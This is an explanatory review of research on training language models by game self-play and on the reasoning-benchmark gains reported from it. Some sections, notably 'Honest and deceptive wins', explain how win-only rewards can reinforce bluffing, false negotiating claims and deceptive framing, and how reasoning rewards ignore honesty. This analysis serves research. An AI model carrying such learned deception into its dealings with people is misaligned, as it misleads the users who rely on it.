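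Early in training, a model that loses every game gets a reward of −1 each time, so its baseline falls towards −1 and its advantages shrink to zero. Self-play avoids this problem because the model faces an equally weak opponent and wins about half the time.

Training against the random player collapsed. In a separate overview of the work, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the number of turns, because a model has to make valid moves throughout a game to earn any reward. A model that gets the format right half the time would complete five turns without a mistake in only 3% of games. But models trained against the Mistral and Gemini opponents faced the same difficulty and still learned to make valid moves, so this can't be the whole explanation.

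Yuan and colleagues also found that fixed opponents taught narrower skills. When moving first at tic-tac-toe, their tic-tac-toe model scored 88 after training against a fixed expert and 75 after self-play. At Connect Four, which it hadn't practised, it scored 20 after training against the expert and 31 after self-play. The poker model trained against a fixed expert scored zero on all five games other than Kuhn Poker, including Leduc Hold'em. Zeros across such different games suggest that it had stopped producing usable moves, rather than just learned one opponent's habits too well. Both comparisons involved two-player games; He and colleagues found the opposite in hidden-role games.

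Self-play can also give a model too little to learn from when the games are too simple. Two good tic-tac-toe players always draw, and if every sensible move leads to a draw, all those moves earn the same reward. When Li and colleagues used self-play on the three original games, the share of draws rose from about 10% to between 25% and 31%. On their larger collection of games, it stayed between 3% and 15%.

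The choice of opponent probably affects which misleading tactics last. In self-play, the same model plays both sides, so a successful bluff makes it more likely to bluff again but also less likely to fold in the position where it was fooled. The tactic becomes less effective as the opponent adapts. A fixed opponent never adapts, so a trick that works once can keep working for the rest of training.

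### Honest and deceptive wins

Every method described so far adjusts the credit for a result without accounting for how the player achieved it. If a player truthfully says it needs wood in one negotiation, falsely says it doesn't in another, and wins both, the engine returns +1 each time. With the same baseline, the update reinforces the false claim as strongly as the true one.

Every win earns the same credit, but the approach that wins more often becomes more common. Suppose a model is candid in half of its negotiations, winning 50% of them, and misleading in the other half, winning 60%. If there are no draws, the average return is 0 for candour and 0.2 for misleading the other side. The baseline is 0.1, so the average advantages are −0.1 and +0.1. Training will therefore make the model more misleading, even though nobody set out to reward deception. If candour won more often, training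 would make the model more candid.

In He and colleagues' training on hidden-role games, outright falsehoods became rarer as framing became more common. This is roughly what one would expect if vague accusations help a player win and checkable lies tend to backfire.

The extra rewards in Yuan and colleagues' training don't help, because they concern only the format and length of a response. Li and colleagues' checks on new games don't help either, because their instructions require GPT-5 to explain why playing each game well takes step-by-step deduction, but not whether it also takes bluffing.

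A reward based on a model's reasoning need not reward honesty. In *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a model writes down what it thinks its opponent intended, what the opponent expects it to do now, and what the opponent will do next. The original model judges how closely these guesses match the opponent's own written reasoning and actual next move, and closer matches earn more credit. A player who bluffs can therefore earn credit for correctly predicting that the opponent will fold, and the opponent can earn credit for correctly identifying the bluff.

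## Reported gains on mathematics and general reasoning

Gains in mathematics and general reasoning from training on games depend heavily on the starting model. In studies published since 2025, base models gained about eight to ten percentage points on average, while most models that had already been post-trained gained between one and four.

A score is usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. The mathematics tests include MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and two American school competitions, AIME and the easier AMC. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. One extra correct answer adds 3.3 points on a single year's AIME, which has 30 problems, and 2.5 points on the AMC set, which has 40. An average over seven or eight tests is therefore better evidence than a large gain on one of them.

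### Early gains from a word game

The earliest of these results came from Adversarial Taboo in 2024. Cheng and colleagues began with imitation because the open models of the time couldn't reliably follow the rules. GPT-4 played both sides of one game for each of 30,000 common English words, and the models learned to reproduce the winners' turns. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model preserved their general language ability. The researchers later found that about 5,000 games would have worked almost as well.

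The next three rounds of self-play used secret words from a list of the 50,000 most common. The researchers trained the model only on the winners' turns, because training it to avoid the losers' turns had made training unstable and damaged its language. They also mixed in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses from GPT-3, so that the model wouldn't lose its other abilities as it learned to play Taboo.

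The table gives the average scores of the two models, LLaMA-2-7B from Meta and Baichuan-2-13B from the Chinese company Baichuan. The "7B" and "13B" in their names are their sizes in billions of *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Stage | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| After imitating GPT-4 | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| After one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
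| After two rounds | 52.19 | 56.52 |
| After three rounds | 52.58 | 56.75 |

Just under a third of LLaMA's gain and about half of Baichuan's came from imitating GPT-4, before any self-play. The Alpaca examples may account for some of the rest.

The eight tests covered logic, common sense and general knowledge rather than competition mathematics. Cheng and colleagues averaged the scores with a geometric mean, the eighth root of their product, which gives more weight to gains on tests where the model started low. LLaMA's score on LogiQA 2, a set of logic questions, rose from 25.3 to 31.0, accounting for more than a third of its overall gain. With an ordinary average, LLaMA would have gained 2.8 points instead of 3.4. Baichuan's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.0 to 57.8.

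The researchers also trained LLaMA on two non-adversarial games, in which neither player gains by misleading the other. In 20 Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking questions. Guess-My-City works the same way, but the answer is a city. After imitation and self-play, the averages were 47.79 for 20 Questions and 48.78 for Guess-My-City, both below the untrained model's 49.17.

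The games differ in breadth as well as in competition, so the competition in Taboo may not explain the difference in results. Taboo used tens of thousands of words on every sort of topic, while Cheng and colleagues suggest that Guess-My-City was too narrow. In 20 Questions, imitation lowered the average to 46.43, and self-play then recovered some of the loss.

### Larger gains from three simple games

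Liu and colleagues reported much larger gains in 2025, this time on tests that included competition mathematics. The table shows the averages over eight tests for five models trained on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. The figures come from the version of their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
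| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

The two Qwen models are base models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Octothinker-8B is a Llama model with extra training to prepare it for reinforcement learning. These three gained at least eight points each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, gained two. The last model, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, gained the least.

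This pattern suggests that part of what the base models learned from the games is what they would also have learned from ordinary post-training. The games may still have helped the other two models, but a developer who already has a good reasoning model should expect gains closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

The ICLR abstract describes Liu and colleagues' gains as "up to 10%", meaning ten percentage points. Qwen3-4B-Base improved by almost a third relative to its starting score. The same model achieved most of this gain, reaching 43.4, when trained on Kuhn Poker alone instead of all three games.

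The abstract of the first version, from June 2025, reports that training Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn Poker alone added 8.6 points in mathematics and 8.4 in general reasoning, and that the DeepSeek model gained 2.0 points. In the ICLR version, the Qwen model gained 9.4 points over all eight tests and the DeepSeek model gained 1.4. The ICLR version averages 32 attempts at each AIME and AMC problem, so those scores depend much less on luck.

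In the first version, the gains from poker were uneven across benchmarks. The 2024 AIME score rose from 10.0% to 13.3%, which is one more problem out of 30. MATH500 rose from 65.8% to 76.4% and MMLU-Pro from 47.2% to 57.7%. The largest gain was on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, where the score rose from 24.3% to 42.4%. Without Minerva, the average gain would have been about 7 points instead of 8.5.

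### Models working alone and together

Yuan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a model of the same size that had already been trained for reasoning. They tested it alone on seven sets of mathematics, science and general questions, and also in two systems where several instances of a model work together. In Multi-Agent Debate, one side defends an answer, the other opposes it, and a judge decides. In AutoGen, the instances cooperate through an exchange in which one proposes an answer and another responds.

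| Training | Alone | Debate | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn Poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different testing software for single models and for groups. The gap between 60.74 and 72.45 therefore doesn't measure the benefit of debate.

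Working alone, the model trained on all three games gained only about 2 points. Most of this came from AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, where its score rose from 39.8% before training to 52.0% after. Its AIME and GPQA scores fell. The untrained model scored 80.7% on AQUA in the debating system, so its low score when working alone probably had more to do with how it presented its answers, or how the software read them, than with its algebra.

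In the two group systems, the same trained model gained 3.5 and 3.0 points. The paper's abstract highlights gains of 10 points on AIME and 7.6 on GPQA. The AIME gain comes from the cooperative system, where the model answered 20 questions correctly instead of 17. The GPQA gain comes from the debating system, where it answered 90 of 198 questions correctly instead of 75. The GPQA gain is the more reliable of the two, though it is also the best result from a large table.

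Yuan and colleagues argue that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for cooperation. The single-game results support only part of this. The models trained on tic-tac-toe and poker did better in debate than the one trained on Hanabi, a cooperative game, but the poker model did exactly as well as the Hanabi model in the cooperative system. A further experiment supports their argument better, since training on only the two competitive games, without Hanabi, lowered the average from 82.15 to 80.34 in the cooperative system but only from 75.96 to 75.24 in debate.

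The models' written reasoning partly shows what they carried over. In one debate, the tic-tac-toe model wrote that it was on the negative side and should look for a different answer and convince the judge. The system requires this, but it means arguing for an assigned position instead of just solving the problem. On GPQA, failures in which debaters ignored one another or strayed from the task fell by 11.5%, while formatting errors and similar faults fell by about 7%.

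The larger Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points in debate and 3.9 in cooperation after the same training. Gains were far larger on unfamiliar games than on any average of academic tests, as would be expected given that those games are more like the training games. The 4B model improved by 28.7% in Leduc Hold'em, the larger poker game, and by 22.9% in a larger version of Hanabi.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

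A poker player can win with a rule that is useless elsewhere, such as "King beats Queen", and a reward for winning reinforces that rule as strongly as it reinforces careful calculation. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to favour reasoning that might be useful outside the game. They kept the three games and separate baselines of Liu and colleagues, and had GPT-4 give two scores to each player's reasoning in a sample of the games.

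One score, φ, measures how abstract the reasoning is. It is high if the reasoning uses general concepts such as expected value, follows a reusable structure such as going through cases, and appeals to principles instead of experience. GPT-4 marks each of these three qualities as 0, 0.5 or 1, and φ is their weighted average. The instructions suggest replacing the game's terms with variables, so that "King" becomes "Option A", and checking whether the argument still makes sense.

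The other score, ψ, measures how the reasoning develops over the game. GPT-4 judges whether it becomes deeper, adapts to what the opponent does, and builds on earlier conclusions. Each of these gets −1, 0 or +1, so ψ is negative when the reasoning deteriorates. The new advantage, A′, combines both scores with the original advantage, A:

A′ = φA + 0.2ψ

Suppose a win has an advantage of 0.8. With top marks on both scores, it becomes 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. If the reasoning relies wholly on rules of thumb and gets worse from turn to turn, φ is 0 and ψ is −1, so the advantage becomes −0.2 and training discourages the way the player won. Oddly, a loss with highly abstract reasoning carries its full penalty, while a loss that relies wholly on rules of thumb carries no penalty for losing, because φ is 0.

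Neither score measures honesty, and a well-calculated bluff can do well on both. Feng and colleagues include among their examples of abstract reasoning a poker remark that folding early can help a player "to bluff later". The method also loses one advantage of training on games, a reward that doesn't depend on any model's judgement. To check that the scores weren't peculiar to GPT-4, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash re-score about 200 games. The three models' scores agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.82.

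The table compares Qwen3-4B-Base before training, after ordinary self-play, and after self-play with the two extra scores. The average covers the same eight tests Liu and colleagues used. HumanEval is a test of writing short programs.

| Test | Before | Ordinary self-play | With added scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
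| Minerva Math | 24.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Average of eight | 33.1 | 37.5 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 67.9 | 77.4 | 77.9 |

The added scores raised results by nearly 6 points on average over ordinary self-play. They made almost no difference to programming, where ordinary self-play had already produced nearly all of the gain.

The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Feng and colleagues ran ordinary self-play with the published code, and their run scored lower on all eight tests than Liu and colleagues had reported in the first version of their paper. Using that version's average of 41.6 would cut the advantage to less than 2 points. The ICLR version's average of 44.5 is higher than the new method's, although the testing procedures differ.

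The choice of 0.2 as the weight on ψ may also have helped. The researchers tried five weights on these same tests and used the best one for their main result. The averages for the other four ranged from about 39 to 42, still above the average for the researchers' own run of ordinary self-play, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on choosing the right weight.

They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. Self-play with the added scores again beat ordinary self-play, by 2.8 points on MATH500 and 1.6 on GPQA. The paper gives no results for this model before the self-play, so it's unclear how much the games themselves helped.

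### Tests beyond mathematics

Most of this work measures reasoning with exam questions, which have little to do with some of the skills games require. *GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added tests of writing and social understanding. In *CommonGen*, a model writes a sentence using a given set of words, and GPT-4o compares it with a reference sentence. *SocialIQA* asks questions about everyday social situations. The other two tests were MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

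The training combined ordinary mathematics problems with three types of games: matrix games, tic-tac-toe, and Who's the Spy. In a matrix game, both players choose an action from a table that lists what each would receive. Who's the Spy is a hidden-role word game, much like Undercover, in which players give two rounds of descriptions and then vote. The opponents in tic-tac-toe and Who's the Spy were a fixed model, Qwen3-14B, so this wasn't self-play.

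The researchers found that mixing the tasks in each update worked badly. Games and mathematics problems produce updates of very different sizes, and averaging them can work poorly for all of them. The researchers therefore updated the model on one task at a time, in rotation. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | CommonGen | SocialIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
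| None | 71.4 | 40.2 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 53.4 |
| Mathematics only | 66.5 | 32.5 | 35.2 | 75.9 | 52.5 |
| Mathematics and games, mixed | 69.2 | 36.4 | 31.7 | 74.6 | 53.0 |
| Mathematics and games, in rotation | 72.7 | 44.1 | 37.2 | 75.6 | 57.4 |

The paper's introduction reports that adding games raised the average score from 42.00 to 57.39. The 42.00 appears to be a mistake, because the four scores for the model trained only on mathematics average 52.5. Adding games and training in rotation therefore raised the average by about 5 points, not 15. The gain over the untrained model is 4 points.

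Two-thirds of those 4 points came from CommonGen, where training on mathematics alone also produced a large improvement. Scores hardly changed on SocialIQA, the test on which a hidden-role game might be expected to help most. A model trained only on Who's the Spy scored 74.9% on it, slightly worse than before training.

The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct improved from 27.6% to between 60.7% and 65.9% on SocialIQA, whichever single task it trained on. Even training on mathematics produced this gain, so the low initial score probably had a cause other than poor social understanding. The extra tasks also lowered the model's MATH500 score, from 43.2% after training on mathematics alone to 31.8% with all three games in the rotation.

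### Gains from games without bluffing

Models trained only on tic-tac-toe, which gives players nothing to bluff about, gained about as much as models trained on games that allow bluffing. In Yuan and colleagues' tests of single models, training on tic-tac-toe added 2.8 points and training on Kuhn Poker added 0.6. Feng and colleagues, using their added scores, found gains over the eight tests of 7.6 points for tic-tac-toe, 8.9 for Kuhn Poker and 7.3 for Simple Negotiation. Lyu and colleagues' 7B model gained 2.9 points from tic-tac-toe and 0.6 from Who's the Spy, while their smaller model did about equally well with either game.

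The differences between games are small and don't consistently favour one kind, so these figures are weak evidence of which game is best. They do make it unlikely that a model has to practise deceiving an opponent to get most of the benefit. A combination of games did better than any single one in Feng and colleagues' experiments, but it included poker and negotiation, so the result doesn't show whether the extra benefit requires those two games.

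### Model sizes and use in industry

All of these models are small, with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both found that the gains didn't shrink noticeably between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but that is weak evidence about much larger models. Cheng and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both note that they haven't tested larger models. The largest models also tend to have had extensive reasoning training, and models with such training have gained the least from games.

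The experiments required little computing time or money. Training Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models took at most 28 hours on eight graphics processors. Feng and colleagues used two processors for a total of about 30 processor-hours and paid about $100 per run for GPT-4's scoring. Longer training may not help much, at least with games this simple, because Liu and colleagues found that the gains began to level off.

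Companies have taken part in this research from the beginning. Cheng and colleagues worked mainly at Tencent, and the later teams included researchers from Sea AI Lab in Singapore and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Their experiments used openly available models and do not show whether any large developer uses game self-play to post-train its own products.

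## Where the reasoning gains come from

Poker and tic-tac-toe contain no algebra, so it isn't obvious why playing them should improve a model's algebra. One explanation is that play teaches general operations, such as splitting a problem into cases, which also work in mathematics. Another is that training leads the model to make better use of reasoning it could already do. A third is that the model may mainly learn to complete its answers and format them so that a program can read them. All three could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about whether bluffing and concealment also transfer.

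### Patterns in the written reasoning

Liu and colleagues favour the idea that play teaches general operations. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 examine the reasoning in 290 games of Kuhn Poker, mainly winning ones, and in 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. These games and attempts came from the start of training, the 128th update and the end. GPT-4.1 looked for recurring patterns without a predefined list, then counted how often each appeared.

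Three patterns were common in both settings. In *case-by-case analysis*, the model considers each possibility separately, such as folding and calling in poker, or n = 0, n = 1 and n = 2 in an equation. In *expected-value calculation*, it weights each outcome by its probability. In *pattern recognition*, it notices regularities, such as an opponent's betting habits or the fact that three consecutive whole numbers always add up to a multiple of three. The table shows how common each pattern was late in training.

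| Pattern | Poker games | Mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case analysis | 72% | 71% |
| Expected-value calculation | 78% | 28% |
| Pattern recognition | 35% | 45% |

The trained model uses case-by-case analysis at almost the same rate in poker and mathematics (72% and 71%), which Liu and colleagues describe as nearly perfect transfer. The match doesn't establish transfer, because a model that had always split mathematics problems into cases, and learned nothing from poker, could produce the same figures.

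A rise in the patterns during training would be better evidence, and Liu and colleagues report that the patterns became more common in the games while the model's mathematics score rose from 31.2 to 39.6. But almost any training that improves a model's mathematics might make its reasoning more orderly. To show that the games were responsible, the researchers needed to count the same patterns in a model trained on ordinary mathematics problems, and they didn't. They also asked GPT-4.1 to find the clearest examples of transfer and explain why some patterns transfer well, which assumes that transfer took place.

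One of the paper's examples suggests that the patterns alone aren't enough. The problem asked for several ages from the history of the universe, rounded to the nearest power of ten. Early in training, the model did not separate the parts and gave the universe's present age as 14 billion years instead of 10 billion. By the 128th update, it treated each part as a separate case but still got the rounding wrong. Only later did it reach the correct answer, using much the same structure.

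Changing the reasoning patterns and then measuring the scores can provide better evidence of cause than counting the patterns. Feng and colleagues came closer to such an experiment when they rewarded reasoning for being abstract and for developing over a game. Five people rated samples of the reasoning for abstraction on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.48 for the baseline model, 3.24 after ordinary self-play and 4.06 with the added rewards. The models' average scores on the eight reasoning tests rose in the same order, although some individual scores didn't.

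When Feng and colleagues removed the reward for development, the abstraction rating remained high, at 3.82, but the model solved about two fewer AIME problems and three fewer AMC problems. These differences are too small to prove much, but they suggest that abstraction alone didn't produce the gain. The added rewards came from GPT-4, so the model may have learned from GPT-4's judgement of good reasoning as well as from play.

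Results on unfamiliar games are equally hard to interpret. In Pig Dice, a player can keep rolling a die to collect points but loses the turn's points on a 1. Liu and colleagues use the game to test whether skill at judging probabilities carries over from poker. Their poker-trained model won 91.7% of its games against models trained on tic-tac-toe or negotiation, which seems to support the idea.

Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, all three models won between 97% and 99% of their games, as did an instruction-following model without the self-play training. The untrained base model won 0.2%. Because the jump was this large whichever game the model had practised, it probably comes more from learning to make valid moves than from learning about probability.

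### Imitation, play and practice at writing out reasoning

To separate the effect of self-play from that of good examples, Liu and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, play the three games against itself, then fine-tuned smaller models on 25,000 of its winning games. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 5.7 points from imitation, compared with 10.5 from self-play, and Qwen3-8B-Base gained 6.6, compared with 10.1. Octothinker gained only 1.2 points from imitation but 8.0 from self-play.

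The two Qwen models got more than half of the gain from imitating a stronger model's games, without playing any themselves. Doubling the number of imitated games left the 4B model's average at 39.7, so more examples alone don't explain the rest. The gain from imitation can't be credited only to practice at writing out reasoning, because the examples also contain the stronger model's ideas about how to play.

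Li and colleagues ran a more informative set of comparisons, again with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. They used the same amount of text to train three models, one to imitate the teacher's play on the three original games, a second to imitate its play on the larger collection, and a third to imitate its solutions to problems that weren't games. For a fourth model, they kept the prompts and final moves from the larger collection but deleted the reasoning. The table gives Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

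| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation of moves, with the reasoning removed | 28.8 |
| Imitation on the three original games | 60.6 |
| Imitation on non-game problems | 60.8 |
| Imitation on the larger collection of games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Imitation on the larger collection added 17.0 points, and imitation on non-game problems added 15.3, so about nine-tenths of the gain was available without any games. Both kinds of training imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, which seems to matter far more than whether the reasoning is about a game.

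The remaining difference understates the benefit of the games, because the non-game problems had two advantages. Competition mathematics made up 43% of them, and the researchers kept only solutions with the correct answer. The model that imitated games still did better on the mathematics tests, scoring 45.7 against 40.6.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic in their new games, some of which rank hands by a total, or by the remainder after dividing a total by a fixed number. The three original games involve less calculation, and the model trained to imitate play in them scored 39.6 in mathematics. This is the best evidence that models learn particular operations from games. But the training examples for the new games included the teacher's arithmetic, so the model needn't have learned it by playing.

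Li and colleagues also point out that imitation helped most with the abilities that games exercise most. Scores rose by 28.5 points in logic, 18.9 in spatial reasoning, 13.2 in mathematics and 6.7 in knowledge. The gains from imitation on non-game problems followed the same order, at 29.2, 20.9, 8.1 and 4.5 points. Those problems also included logic and spatial puzzles, so the order is not enough to conclude that games had a special effect.

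The model that scored 28.8 had learned to skip its reasoning and answered immediately in 99.9% of its responses, so the score is not evidence that learning a format is useless or harmful. Three other models did the same after this training, and often put the answer in square brackets as if it were a move in a game. The experiment shows how much these models depend on writing out their reasoning. Measuring the value of format would require training that corrects the layout of an answer without changing the reasoning.

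Other results suggest that much of what Liu and colleagues' model learned at first was how to play in the required format. Its games lasted an average of 1.69 moves before training and 9.55 at the end. Tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves to win, so many of the early games must have ended because a player made an invalid move.

But practice with the format and with written reasoning can't explain all of the gains. After self-play on Kuhn Poker, the model averaged 43.4 on Liu and colleagues' eight tests. After training on the same game against a fixed opponent, it averaged 33.4 when the opponent was Gemini and 29.6 when it was Mistral. The untrained model scored 34.0, with the help of worked examples on two of the tests. All three trained models had practised the same format and received the same kind of reward, so self-play's lead of 10 to 14 points came from the choice of opponent.

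Self-play added much less once a model had already imitated a good player. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it raised the four models' scores by 0.3 to 2.8 points. These figures may slightly overstate the gain, because the researchers selected one of several saved versions from each self-play run but used the final version of each imitation run. If self-play taught operations that imitation couldn't, the gain would probably be larger.

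Liu and colleagues' comparison with ordinary mathematics training also suggests that different training methods produce much the same improvement. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 12.0 points, and self-play raised it by 10.5. Using both added 12.5 points when the games came first and 14.1 when the mathematics came first, far less than the 22.5 expected if they taught separate skills. Some of the shortfall may be because each additional point is harder to gain.

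### More games, and a model they barely helped

When Li and colleagues increased the number of game families (a game and its variants) from 4 to 23, while holding the number of recorded games constant, the average rose from 59.1 to 63.5. The biggest improvement came between 4 and 8 families. The benefit of variety suggests that the model was learning more than a format, since all the games require an answer in the same kind of box.

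With all 29 families, adding more recorded games also raised the average, from 57.0 to 62.3 over roughly the first 1,000 games, but further games didn't raise it more. A thousand or so games seems too few to teach a model mathematics or logic from scratch, but it could be enough to teach it when to use reasoning it already has. Variety might help by showing the model that the same approach works on many kinds of problem.

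Games did much less for Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. Its average was 43.1 before training and 42.7 after imitating play on the three original games. The larger collection raised it to 47.9, but non-game problems raised it to 53.7. Its score on the science questions in GPQA fell from 32.2 to 20.1 after training on the larger collection, and fell even lower after training on the three original games.

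Mistral-Nemo could learn from the teacher's reasoning, since the non-game problems added more than 10 points, but it carried little over from games. This counts against the claim that games teach operations useful everywhere, and suggests that the benefit depends on what a model can already connect with the game. The advantage of games over non-game problems isn't limited to Qwen models, though. GLM-4-9B, from another developer, went from 54.3 to 65.1 with the larger collection and gained less from non-game problems.

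### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings it out

The same question arises for reinforcement learning in general. Suppose a base model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, and training raises this to 50%. With 256 attempts, the base model would already have had a better than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once, so the training may only have made an existing solution more likely.

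Researchers therefore give both models many attempts and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. This measure is called *pass@k*, where k is the number of attempts. If p is the probability of success on one attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the base model catches up when k is large, training has mainly made solutions it could already find more likely. If the trained model solves problems that the base model still can't, training has extended what the model can do.

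*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that Yue and colleagues used this test in 2025 and found that base models did catch up. It also cites evidence that base models already go back over their work and check it, habits that researchers often credit to reinforcement learning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) discusses a stronger effect, in which the trained model solves fewer distinct problems than the base model when both have many attempts.

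That evidence came mainly from mathematics and programming. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in longer tasks, such as finding a product on a simulated shopping site. It compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three sets of tasks. In 36 of the 42 comparisons, extra attempts helped the base model more than the post-trained version.

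The effect was large for Gemma-4-31B, a Google model. With 128 attempts per task, the base model completed over 85% of the shopping tasks at least once, and the post-trained version completed 56%. Post-training raised the share of tasks the model completed every time from zero to 26%, but also raised the share it never completed from 12% to 44%.

These results apply less clearly to models trained on games. The models that Oh and colleagues tested had gone through several kinds of post-training, not just reinforcement learning. The effect was also weaker in small models, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma base model didn't overtake its post-trained version on the shopping tasks within 128 attempts. Most of the models in the game research are closer to that size.

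Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, examined the process more directly by controlling which methods a small Qwen model knew. They invented an arithmetic with 11 symbols and two kinds of problem. In one, the model carries out a series of steps, and in the other it is given the result and has to find the starting value. It could work forwards through the steps or backwards from the result, and each method suits one kind of problem.

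The researchers first fine-tuned the model on short examples of one method or both, then applied reinforcement learning to longer problems. Models fine-tuned on only the forward method levelled off at about 60% correct, and those fine-tuned on only the backward method at about 50%. Models fine-tuned on both reached at least 95%, because they learned which method to use for which problem. Training also made the methods more reliable on long problems, but the researchers saw no new method appear.

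There is also good evidence on the other side. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports on a model that writes formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of about 300 problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% afterwards. After the training, it solved 33 problems it hadn't solved before and failed one it had. The earlier model was still improving with more attempts, so it might have solved some of the 33 if given more than 256.

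In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that trained models also stayed ahead on tasks that take several turns, as games do. But the trained model's individual steps were no better. Given the same situation, it chose a better next step than the base model 46.8% of the time in a programming task and 42.8% in a grid puzzle. After a mistake, however, it chose the better step about two-thirds of the time.

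Zhu and colleagues suggest that training helps a model combine ordinary steps into a long, successful sequence. If a base model has a 50% chance of taking each of ten necessary steps, it will complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. A trained model that regularly completes all ten has, in practice, gained a new ability, even though the base model could already take each step.

Whether the base model catches up may also depend on how much help it gets with format. Oh and colleagues gave their base models a simple prompt and software that accepted loosely formatted commands. On a test of using software tools, this raised the average share of tasks solved within 32 attempts from 15% to 49%. Without that help, the base models would have appeared to lack abilities they had.

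Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues report average success on a single attempt, so their results can't settle the question for games. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary training struggles to go beyond the base model because there is no success to reinforce when every attempt at a hard problem fails. Self-play avoids this within a game, because one side usually wins. But a win at poker doesn't show a model how to solve a hard algebra problem, so any benefit to algebra has to come from something the two tasks share.

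### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with their answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the Qwen model's gain largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

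One possible cause is a limit on how far each update can change the model, which can favour responses the model already tends to give, including reasoning that resembles computer code. Another is that the model had seen the test before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of a MATH500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. According to the review, the cause is still uncertain.

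Some of the gain may come from formatting. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the original experiment left out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box, and that this model's scores depend heavily on such details. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that adding the official chat layout to the prompt lowered Qwen base models' scores substantially. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), the model improved slightly on a cleaner test, and on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers suggest that it was learning how to present its answers.

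The starting model matters too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two versions of an OLMo model produced different results after training on the same responses with the same random rewards. The rewards contained no useful information, so the difference must come from how the two versions differed before this training.

Liu and colleagues consider whether their own gains could have a similar cause. They liken random rewards to their games against a random opponent, where training collapsed. The comparison is inexact because a player's result against a random opponent still depends on how well it plays, and the training may have collapsed for other reasons. A closer test would keep the self-play games but decide the winner by coin toss.

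The models' scores on other tests are better evidence that the gains from self-play differ from the effect of random rewards. After self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base more than doubled its score on the 2025 AIME, from 6.2% to 13.3%, whereas the gains from random rewards largely vanished on that test. It gained less than five points on MATH500, where random rewards had helped Qwen2.5-Math most. Better formatting could still account for part of the gains from self-play.

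### What each explanation predicts about tactics

Most of these results fit the idea that self-play helps models make better use of the reasoning they already have. That would explain why 1,000 games are enough, why the gains from games and mathematics overlap, and why Mistral-Nemo benefits so little. Learning the format probably accounts for some of the early gains in base models, and the games that involve arithmetic may also teach some calculation.

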